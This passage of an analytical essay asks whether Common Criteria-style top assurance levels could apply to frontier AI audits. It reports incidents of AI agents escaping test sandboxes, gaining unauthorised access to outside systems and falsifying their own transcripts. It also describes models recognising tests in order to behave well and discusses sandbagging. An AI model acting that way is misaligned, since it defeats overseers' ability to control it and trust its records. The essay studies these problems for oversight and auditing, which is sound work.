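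Shapiro also thought the scale was too generous. The mailing-list message *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) described "grade inflation", in which the people behind the standard slightly exaggerated what each level achieved so that vendors wouldn't find assurance impossibly hard. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Shapiro judged EAL1 to EAL5 "not good enough for commercial or military use" and EAL6 and EAL7 promising but too little explored to justify confidence. In this view, the upper levels give buyers confidence in the specification but not in the code.

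Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, went further in the same article, saying that evaluators were testing the paperwork rather than the product. That is too strong, since evaluators test the product at every level. But the higher levels mostly add documentation and analysis, and a flaw can go unnoticed through both if nobody thinks to look for it.

### When a correct certificate tells a buyer little

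Patel's October 2026 study sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes. It draws on public documents and on Patel's work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mostly testing network and server products. Patel makes no claim about how often each failure happens.

The American scheme had already dropped levels by then, so Patel doesn't ask whether a higher one would help. The last column below is an estimate based on what the standard requires at each level.

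| Class of failure | Example | Would a higher level help? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly drawn boundary | The evaluation leaves out features customers rely on | No, the vendor draws the boundary at every level |
| Product doesn't meet the chosen profile | A required audit store is missing | No |
| Product doesn't behave as claimed | It accepts an outdated protocol that it should reject | Partly, through deeper testing |
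| Poor evidence | A record shows that a login failed but not why | No, there is more evidence to get wrong |
| Poorly understood cryptography | The vendor can't explain where a bought-in chip gets its randomness | Partly, through more design evidence |
| Uneven testing | Evaluators test a device thoroughly as a server but hardly as a client | Partly, through stricter rules on coverage |
| Limited search for vulnerabilities | Evaluators never learn that the product contains an old library | Partly, through a stronger assumed attacker |
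| Unusable instructions | A secure setting disappears when the device restarts | No, the requirements for manuals are the same |
| Drift after certification | An administrator turns on an old cipher and forgets about it | No |

Five of the nine classes would probably persist at EAL7, which helps explain why the effect of the level might be hard to see in vulnerability records. The classes may differ greatly in importance, so their number doesn't show how much of the problem a higher level leaves unsolved.

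The sec-certs study describes a network camera with a boundary problem. The camera's certification report stated that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. Janovsky and colleagues concluded that the evaluators had probably not tested the network interface. A more thorough evaluation of the rest of the camera would do little to stop an attacker who can plug a laptop into that network.

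The same thing has happened under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to protect keys, reached the standard's highest level. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe its layers of protective mesh and its sensors for temperature and X-rays. But the evaluation did not cover the software that banks ran on the device. An attacker could ignore the physical defences and use that software to join two weak keys into one that it treated as strong, then use that key to extract the others.

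Uneven testing is harder for a buyer to detect, because the certificate records a pass however the testing was done. According to Patel, evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, since they control the computer that makes them. To test connections that the device itself starts, they sometimes have to copy their own tools onto it. They can produce some failures, such as a faulty source of random numbers, only in a specially modified version of the device.

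Many administrators also never set up the evaluated configuration. Vendors often describe it in a separate Common Criteria supplement, while administrators follow the ordinary manual. Patel suggests adding a command that reports whether the device is in its evaluated configuration.

A vendor can keep a certificate current without making the product much safer. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one case the vendor had changed the manual to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another vendor waited three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, but their reasons were in documents that customers can't read.

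Murdoch and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the choice of what to certify. In 1970 a US defence task force chaired by Willis Ware recommended certifying a computer's design, then certifying each installation separately and repeating the work periodically. The Common Criteria covers only the design, so a higher level makes the evaluation of the design more thorough but doesn't add an inspection of the customer's own system.

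### Who chooses the laboratory

Murdoch and colleagues also offer an economic explanation for missed flaws. Under the Orange Book, the NSA, which was responsible for protecting the government's secrets, evaluated products itself. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. A vendor will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, while the customer who suffers from a missed flaw has no say in the choice.

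Two safeguards are supposed to prevent this. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work, and a laboratory that repeatedly performs badly can lose its licence. In 2012 the three researchers knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, although laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business. Shapiro told Route Fifty in 2007 that vendors were already switching from evaluators who wouldn't give them what they wanted to others who would.

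The researchers' best-known evidence is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card's PIN. It was supposed to resist attempts to add a device that records PINs. The researchers showed that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recorder. Criminals had used similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs.

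No certification body had approved the i3300, although it often appears in lists of certified products that failed, and Patel calls it certified. A licensed laboratory evaluated the terminal under a scheme run by APACS, then the British banks' payments association. APACS described such products as "Common Criteria evaluated", but vendors sometimes advertised them as certified. The researchers asked for the certification report but were refused, and they couldn't find out which laboratory had done the work.

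So the terminal is weak evidence against the full Common Criteria process. It is better evidence that someone needs to check the work of a laboratory paid by the vendor, as happens in the usual process. Customers can suffer when nobody does, because banks have cited certification in disputes over stolen money while often withholding the reports an expert would need to challenge it.

Certification bodies test laboratories as well as reading their reports. *Inter-CESTI* (2020) describes how France's national certification centre tests its laboratories' skills with yearly challenges. In 2019 all ten laboratories took part in a common challenge on a hardware device, and the organisers deliberately gave software laboratories mostly hardware tests. The paper concerns a French scheme lighter than the Common Criteria, but the same approach could expose a Common Criteria laboratory that misses too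 much.

It is unclear whether the conflict of interest gets better or worse at higher levels. Fewer laboratories can do the work, so vendors have less opportunity to shop around, but each laboratory depends more heavily on a few large customers. Returning the work to government would remove the problem of vendors paying their evaluators, but not necessarily the delay, as Blacker's five-year evaluation showed.

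### Flaws found before the certificate

Vulnerability records show only the flaws that evaluators missed. If a laboratory finds a serious flaw and the vendor repairs it before the product goes on sale, customers may never hear about it. Suppose one product starts with 20 flaws and its laboratory finds 10, while another starts with 100 and its laboratory finds 90. Both products reach the market with 10 flaws. Anyone counting public vulnerabilities would rate the two evaluations equally, although one found nine times as many flaws.

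The main defence of evaluation is therefore plausible but hard to test. Certification bodies don't appear to publish how many flaws laboratories find at each level, and the technical reports that might contain these counts are private. The revision histories in published security targets offer a few clues, because they sometimes show that a vendor changed its claims during the evaluation. However, they don't necessarily show whether the vendor fixed the product or only removed the claim.

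At least one public advisory suggests that evaluators can find the sort of flaw they missed in the STMicroelectronics chip. Nuvoton's *SA-002*, which describes a timing flaw in another trusted platform module, credits the Common Criteria laboratory Serma among the flaw's discoverers. The affected firmware was already in use, so this is not an example of an evaluation catching a flaw before release.

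A certification body could measure the benefit of a higher level directly by planting known flaws in a product, giving copies to laboratories working at EAL2, EAL4 and EAL6, and counting the flaws each one finds. The planted flaws would have to resemble real mistakes, and each level would need several laboratories so that one unusually good evaluator didn't decide the result. The test would be expensive, particularly at EAL6, but it would separate the evaluators' work from the product's initial quality.

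## Could a top assurance level for frontier AI mean anything?

A data diode suits EAL7 because its security claim can be stated in one line, its design is simple enough to describe mathematically, its developer can explain every part, and the product stays the same for years. Only some parts of a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, meet these conditions, so the meaning of a top level would depend on which parts it covered.

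### EAL7's conditions applied to an AI assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer combines the weights with the text it receives to work out what text should come next. Ordinary software and hardware store the weights, pass on users' requests, add the company's instructions, filter questions and answers, and connect the model to tools such as a web browser.

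The surrounding software can have precise security properties. "No request reaches the model without passing through the filter" is one, and engineers could turn it into a formula much like the diode's. The properties that people most want from the model itself are harder to write down. A natural attempt would be:

for all inputs *x*: harmful(model(*x*)) = false

"Harmful" is hard to define because harm depends on what people do with an answer as well as on the answer itself. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or a terrorist. A usable definition would have to account for what happens outside the computer.

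The model fails the design condition even though it is already written in mathematics. Its weights and the rules for combining them determine the probability of every possible answer, but evaluators lack a description simple enough to reason about. The diode's proof took a few lines because the rules for the sending board did not refer to the receiving board's state. In a language model, any word of the input can affect the answer. Evaluators can't check the inputs one by one either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ inputs of just 100 tokens.

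Design evidence is also missing. At EAL6 and above, a developer must map all of the code to the design. An AI company can hand over its training program, training data and weights, but no engineer chose the individual weights. The training program adjusted them automatically to improve the model's answers, so there is no design to map them to.

A company can freeze one set of weights, but the rest of the service changes constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions, filters, search sources, tools, memory and the routing of requests between models among the things that can change the risk while the weights stay the same. Similarly, Patel names AI components as an open problem for the Common Criteria because a certificate describes one configuration at one moment.

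| What EAL7 presupposes | The trained model | The software and hardware around it |
|---|---|---|
| A precise security property | Only for narrow properties | Often possible |
| A design simple enough to model | No | Yes for small parts, such as a kernel or a logging program |
| Full design evidence | Weights and training records, but no design that explains them | Possible if suppliers cooperate |
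| A fixed version | Possible for one set of weights | Possible for small parts, difficult for the whole service |

Dividing the system this way is useful, but harm often involves both sides. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in setting up another organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

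A formally verified kernel might not have prevented any of these incidents, because a kernel can't stop a program from misusing access that its operators gave it, whether on purpose or by mistake.

### What the four AI Assurance Levels grade

Brundage and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by proposing to audit the company instead of a product. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor is in conclusions about a frontier AI developer's safety and security practices. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The Common Criteria has no equivalent, because a product that fails an EAL7 evaluation gets no certificate.

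| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
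| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
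| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities and do some red-teaming, or trying to provoke the system into misbehaving. Otherwise they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model. They also check that the audited model is the one customers use by comparing the two models' statistical signatures.

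From AAL-3 up, the auditors monitor the company continuously and review major decisions as it makes them, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 adds several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and tests that destroy sample hardware to look for tampering. The teams must have no shared dependencies, which addresses a weakness of the Common Criteria, since a single laboratory carried out all the evaluations that missed EUCLEAK.

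In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, according to Brundage and colleagues. They cite an October 2025 review as an assessment at about that level. In it, the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but called both dates uncertain and conditional on large investments starting soon. These are estimates of when the techniques might exist, and a company would still have to agree to an audit.

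The scale resembles the EALs but draws on other sources. Brundage and colleagues explain assurance levels in general with examples from accounting, aviation and nuclear power. Their appendix on other fields covers food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. Neither passage mentions the Common Criteria. The closest link is a citation of a 1998 paper by Jelen and Williams on measuring assurance in computer security. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control treaty verification, where inspectors assume the other side will cheat if it can.

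Assurance levels for frontier AI still face one of the Common Criteria's oldest problems, a badly drawn evaluation boundary. An auditor can correctly find that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The public service may also be secure while the servers that store the weights are exposed. Auditing the whole company is meant to prevent such mistakes, but no EAL covers a whole company.

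AAL-4 mainly adds protection against a dishonest company, but an honest company can be wrong about its own model. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested, and the company believes the results, records them accurately and hides nothing. Auditors at AAL-4 could confirm that the company was honest and its records accurate, but the model could still be dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that the uncertainties remaining at AAL-3 include unknown weaknesses in the best methods for making models act as intended. At the higher AAL-4, they expect auditors to notice quickly if any assumption behind a key safety claim stops being true. But most of the methods they add at that level check people, buildings, chips and records. To check an assumption about what the model will do, auditors would still depend on tests and interpretability,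 the study of a model's inner workings.

### Interpretability as design evidence

If researchers could explain how the weights produce a model's behaviour, that explanation might replace the missing design. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to produce such an explanation by breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has since shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

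Less complete methods have made more progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a particular input, into ordinary text. One language model, *V*, writes a description of an activation *a*, and another, *R*, predicts *a* from the description alone. Training makes *R*(*V*(*a*)) as close to *a* as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

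That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, so the team checked important findings by other methods. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped expose cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

Such findings can change the result of an evaluation. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate then rose to roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate could differ from both figures.

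Patel notes that evaluators of ordinary devices can't always record why a device refused an encrypted login. An auditor who watches a model refuse a dangerous request has the same problem, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model would have refused outside a test.

Interpretability is therefore closer to the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis than to its design evidence. Researchers can use it to find a fault, but they can't conclude much from finding none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about demonstrating misalignment but thinks that a failure to do so "tells us little". A design document that maps every part of a product would be much better evidence that the product has no faults.

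The need for such evidence is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

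### Guarantees and the world they assume

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI should come with quantitative guarantees, and that testing alone can't provide strong enough ones. One of its examples is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene. This is weak evidence that the car's failure rate is below one in a million miles, because a car with exactly that rate would still have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without a failure. To be 95% confident of a lower rate, testers would need about three million miles without a failure, on roads like those the car will meet later.

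Testers of frontier AI can rarely meet that last condition. Some users search for the worst possible input, and a model may be able to tell a test from real use. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The evidence can be a proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

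A waterworks provides a simple case. Suppose an AI system chooses the hourly dose of chlorine, and the specification is that the level must never exceed 4 milligrams per litre. The world model assumes that at least a tenth of the chlorine breaks down each hour and that a dose then adds *u* milligrams per litre:

next level ≤ 0.9 × current level + *u*

A small program blocks any dose above 0.4. If the current level is at most 4, the next is at most 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, so by induction the level never exceeds the limit of 4, whatever dose the AI requests. Nobody has to understand the AI's weights, because the proof concerns the blocking program.

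The water can be unsafe even if the proof is correct, because chlorine breaks down more slowly in cold water. If only a twentieth disappeared each hour, the same doses could push the level toward 8. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) is extremely sceptical that proof will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson argues that engineers have known about the practical limits of formal verification for decades, but that its leading advocates in AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

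*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's authors, singles out these two critiques as the most substantive. Defenders of the approach have several good replies. A world model can be cautious without being accurate. The waterworks could assume the slowest plausible breakdown and lower the maximum dose to 0.2, which would restore the guarantee but leave less room to treat sudden contamination. It could also measure the chlorine and shut off the pump if the level rose faster than predicted. Testing also depends on assumptions about the world, which testers often leave unstated but anyone writing a proof has to list.

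These replies work well for the waterworks, which has one number to control and a pump that operators can switch off, but they are less convincing for a general assistant. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic considered an AI that writes software. The world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered flaw. If it couldn't, the only cautious option would be to forbid all code. Another critic doubted that accepting a weaker guarantee would make the task much easier, since even 50% confidence might require detailed simulations of the AI and its surroundings.

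Progress since 2024 has mostly helped with the verifier, because AI has made long proofs much quicker to write. Faster proving doesn't provide a definition of harm or a trustworthy description of society, so it helps most where the specification concerns software. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the proposals were immature or unworkable but still wanted to keep the part about improving software security.

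### Adding up a safety case

A company deciding whether to release a model will probably have to combine proofs, tests and expert judgement. It can arrange them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. Under the AAL scheme, auditors check most or all of the company's safety case at AAL-2 and every material part of it at AAL-3.

After checking each part of a case, auditors still have to decide how confident to be in its conclusion. Suppose the case depends on five independent steps. The auditors are 95% sure of each of the four steps that concern things like access controls and record keeping, but only 60% sure of the fifth, that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Their confidence that all five steps hold is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49%.

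If the company formally proved one of the four stronger steps, the total would rise only to about 51%. Better evidence about the model's behaviour that raised confidence in that step from 60% to 80% would bring the total to 65%. Real steps are seldom independent, and auditors can't measure their confidence this precisely, but the example shows why top-tier evidence for one step may add little confidence in the whole argument. Brundage and colleagues want research on a standard way to combine such evidence to assess a company's overall risk, and they regard the AALs as an early step toward one.

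### Claims that could carry top-tier evidence

The best candidates for proof are claims about files, records and machines, such as the claim that customers are using the same model the auditors examined. A file of weights can be reduced to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. With hardware attestation, a security chip measures what the computer has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. If the signed hash matches the auditors' hash, the weights are almost certainly identical.

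This evidence is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key, and that protection failed in the TPM-Fail case. Auditors would need to consider such attacks and check that no other model answered any of the requests.

Tamper-evident logs also suit formal methods. Each entry *e* can include a hash of everything before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every later hash, so an auditor who kept the latest hash will notice. Engineers could prove that a small logging program chains the hashes correctly, but not that an entry was true when recorded or that every event produced an entry.

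An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why such logs would be useful. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and that METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. A chained log that the agents couldn't reach would have exposed later edits, though not false statements they wrote at the time.

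METR also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. A hash would have identified the model but would not have restored access to it. Auditors who want to repeat a test need the company to preserve a working copy.

Custody of the weights is harder to prove, because a thief needs only one unrecorded copy. A data diode would stop the weights from leaving a computer over the network, but it would also block the model's answers. A small verified device could instead limit how much data leaves each day. If the weights occupy one terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying them out would take 1,000 days. But that limit would also allow only about 250,000 answers a day, at four kilobytes each. A service that sends 250 million such answers a day transmits as much data daily as the weights contain, so the device would protect a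 storage site better than a busy service. Neither the diode nor the limit would stop an employee from walking out with a drive, which is why AAL-4 includes physical inspections.

Engineers could also prove that the surrounding software enforces rules such as sending every answer through a filter or requiring a person's approval for payments above $100. The filter might still misjudge an answer, and the person might approve a fraudulent payment.

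| Claim | Strongest evidence in prospect | What auditors must still assume or check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the audited weights | Hash and hardware attestation | The chip's key is secret, and no other model answers requests |
| Nobody has altered the log | Hash chain and a verified logging program | Entries were complete and true when written |
| The weights have not left the site | Verified limits on outgoing data, plus inspections | No unrecorded copy exists |
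| Every answer passes through the filter | Proof about the surrounding software | The filter judges answers correctly |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Extensive tests by skilled people | Nobody will find a better way to bring the ability out |
| The model will not deceive its users | Tests, monitoring and interpretability | It behaves the same way when it doesn't detect a test |

Even the claims in the first four rows would need engineering on a scale that nobody has demonstrated. The mathematics of hashes is old, and seL4 shows that small programs can be proved correct, but an AI company would have to apply both across whole data centres. Brundage and colleagues describe one trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined used protected areas of AI chips so that each side could keep its secrets during an evaluation. The trial covered only small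 systems that were not in commercial use.

The last two claims matter most to the public, and no one can currently support them with anything like the evidence EAL7 requires. A single top-level label for the whole company would hide the difference in evidence between claims. An AI certificate could instead rate each claim separately, much as the 2022 Common Criteria allows for the parts of a product. The logging system might then get a top level and the model's honesty a much lower one.

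## Would AI developers seek the top level, and could they afford it?

A leading AI developer could afford the audit fee for AAL-4, the highest of the four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

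The table shows the fees alongside both figures. In it, "several million" is counted as $5 million, and the commitments are spread evenly over ten years, which is a guess at their timing.

| Level | Estimated fee | Share of a year's revenue | Share of a year's spending commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | 0.0004–0.0009% | 0.0003–0.0007% |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 0.0015% or more | 0.0011% or more |
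| AAL-3 or AAL-4 | $5 million a year | 0.007% | 0.006% |

Ordinary Common Criteria vendors paid a far larger share of their revenue for evaluation. If a firewall brought in $50 million a year, a $750,000 EAL4 evaluation cost 1.5% of that revenue, about 200 times the share in the table's last row.

The estimates for the higher levels may be much too low. If an auditor costs $400,000 a year, $5 million pays for about a dozen people, who would have to follow a large company's major decisions as it made them. AAL-4 also needs several separate teams and tests that destroy hardware. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, at $500 million a year, it would be about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue. Smaller developers would have more trouble. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so a company with revenue of $200 million could easily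 own one. That company would spend 2.5% of its revenue if the cost were $5 million a year, and it could not afford $500 million.

Recent work by the evaluator METR gives a rough check on the estimates for the lower levels. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a person-year, or $210,000 at the same assumed rate, though METR did not charge for the work. METR studied only how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI. A full audit would also have to cover misuse, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, so $300,000 looks low even for AAL-1.

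### Costs that no auditor bills for

Delaying a release could cost a company far more than the audit itself. Suppose a new model would raise a company's yearly revenue from $68 billion to $75 billion. Each month spent waiting for an auditor's approval would cost the company nearly $600 million, and a rival may win some of those customers permanently. The proposed audits avoid part of this cost because they examine the company continuously and need not hold up each release. The company would still bear the cost if a regulator or a customer insisted on a finding before the model went on sale.

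Findings can also arrive too late to be much use. The main conclusion of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concerns the models Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before, so those weeks brought about as much progress as seven months at the old rate.

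Seeking a top level would also affect how the company runs its service. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Suppose a company changes its instructions, filters or tools ten times a week, and one change in twenty makes a key assumption false. Its finding would lapse every two weeks on average. To keep a top level, the company would have to delay changes or have auditors on hand to check them.

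Leaks may worry developers more than either. From AAL-3 up, auditors can examine all of the weights and training data, and each person with that access adds another way they could be stolen. The same auditors may also audit competitors. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff have to keep each company's secrets from the other four.

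A company willing to accept all this might still struggle to find auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for people who understand how evaluations of frontier models go wrong, hold no shares in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Many people with that expertise presumably work for AI companies and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period when someone moves between industry and auditing, which would protect independence but further shrink the supply of auditors. There was a similar shortage under the Orange Book, when fewer than 200 people could do its formal work.

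AI can do some of the auditors' work, but this creates a new kind of dependence. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. If every audit team relied on the audited company's model to analyse evidence, a fault in that model could mislead them all. AAL-4 forbids shared dependencies between teams, so its auditors would need tools from elsewhere.

### What developers had accepted by late 2026

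AI developers have gone further toward outside scrutiny than many people would have expected from the Common Criteria record. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, in a pilot that began in February 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving evaluators the kind of access employees have.

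Anthropic announced in October that it had started doing this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in the company's offices, on its equipment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The Common Criteria countries also wanted repeatability when they lowered their recognition ceiling in 2014.

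The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic showed METR figures that a competitor would very much want to see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) includes METR's list of these figures, among them the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

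In return, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its broadest conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

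Readers of METR's report can't see its full evidence, much as a buyer with a Common Criteria certificate can't see the laboratory's technical report. But a certification body reads the laboratory's report before it issues a certificate, and nobody has the equivalent job for METR's evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should subpoena the unredacted version.

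The arrangement did produce findings that Anthropic might not have chosen to publish. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast progress was accelerating. METR relies on donations, so it had less reason to soften those points than an evaluator that depended on fees from Anthropic.

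Two political agreements ask for outside assessment in general terms. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". An audit at AAL-1 would arguably satisfy the third layer.

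Nine national leaders and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. In the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a general passage promises compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The passage addressed to developers is weaker. They are to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets METR evaluate its models can sign this without changing anything, and one that allows no outside evaluation could say that its existing practices don't include it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the agreement lacks teeth.

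Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements. Neither agreement commits a company to a particular level of assurance. Under the arrangements described here, the company still invites the evaluator and can withhold evidence from the public, so it would be hard to reach AAL-4, which is supposed to rule out serious deception by the company.

### What the law requires

European rules come closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, but doesn't require outsiders to do it. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, gives more detail. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adopts the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Signatories agree to test their own models and to have qualified independent evaluators test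 them too.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The second exception is understandable, since there may be no qualified evaluator to hire, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators lowers the requirement just as demand for them is rising.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved. As enacted, the law lets a developer report that it used none. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

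These rules require a company to explain its outside evaluation, and in Europe they usually require it to have some, but they largely let the company decide how deep that evaluation goes. A Common Criteria vendor without a protection profile could likewise choose the depth of its evaluation.

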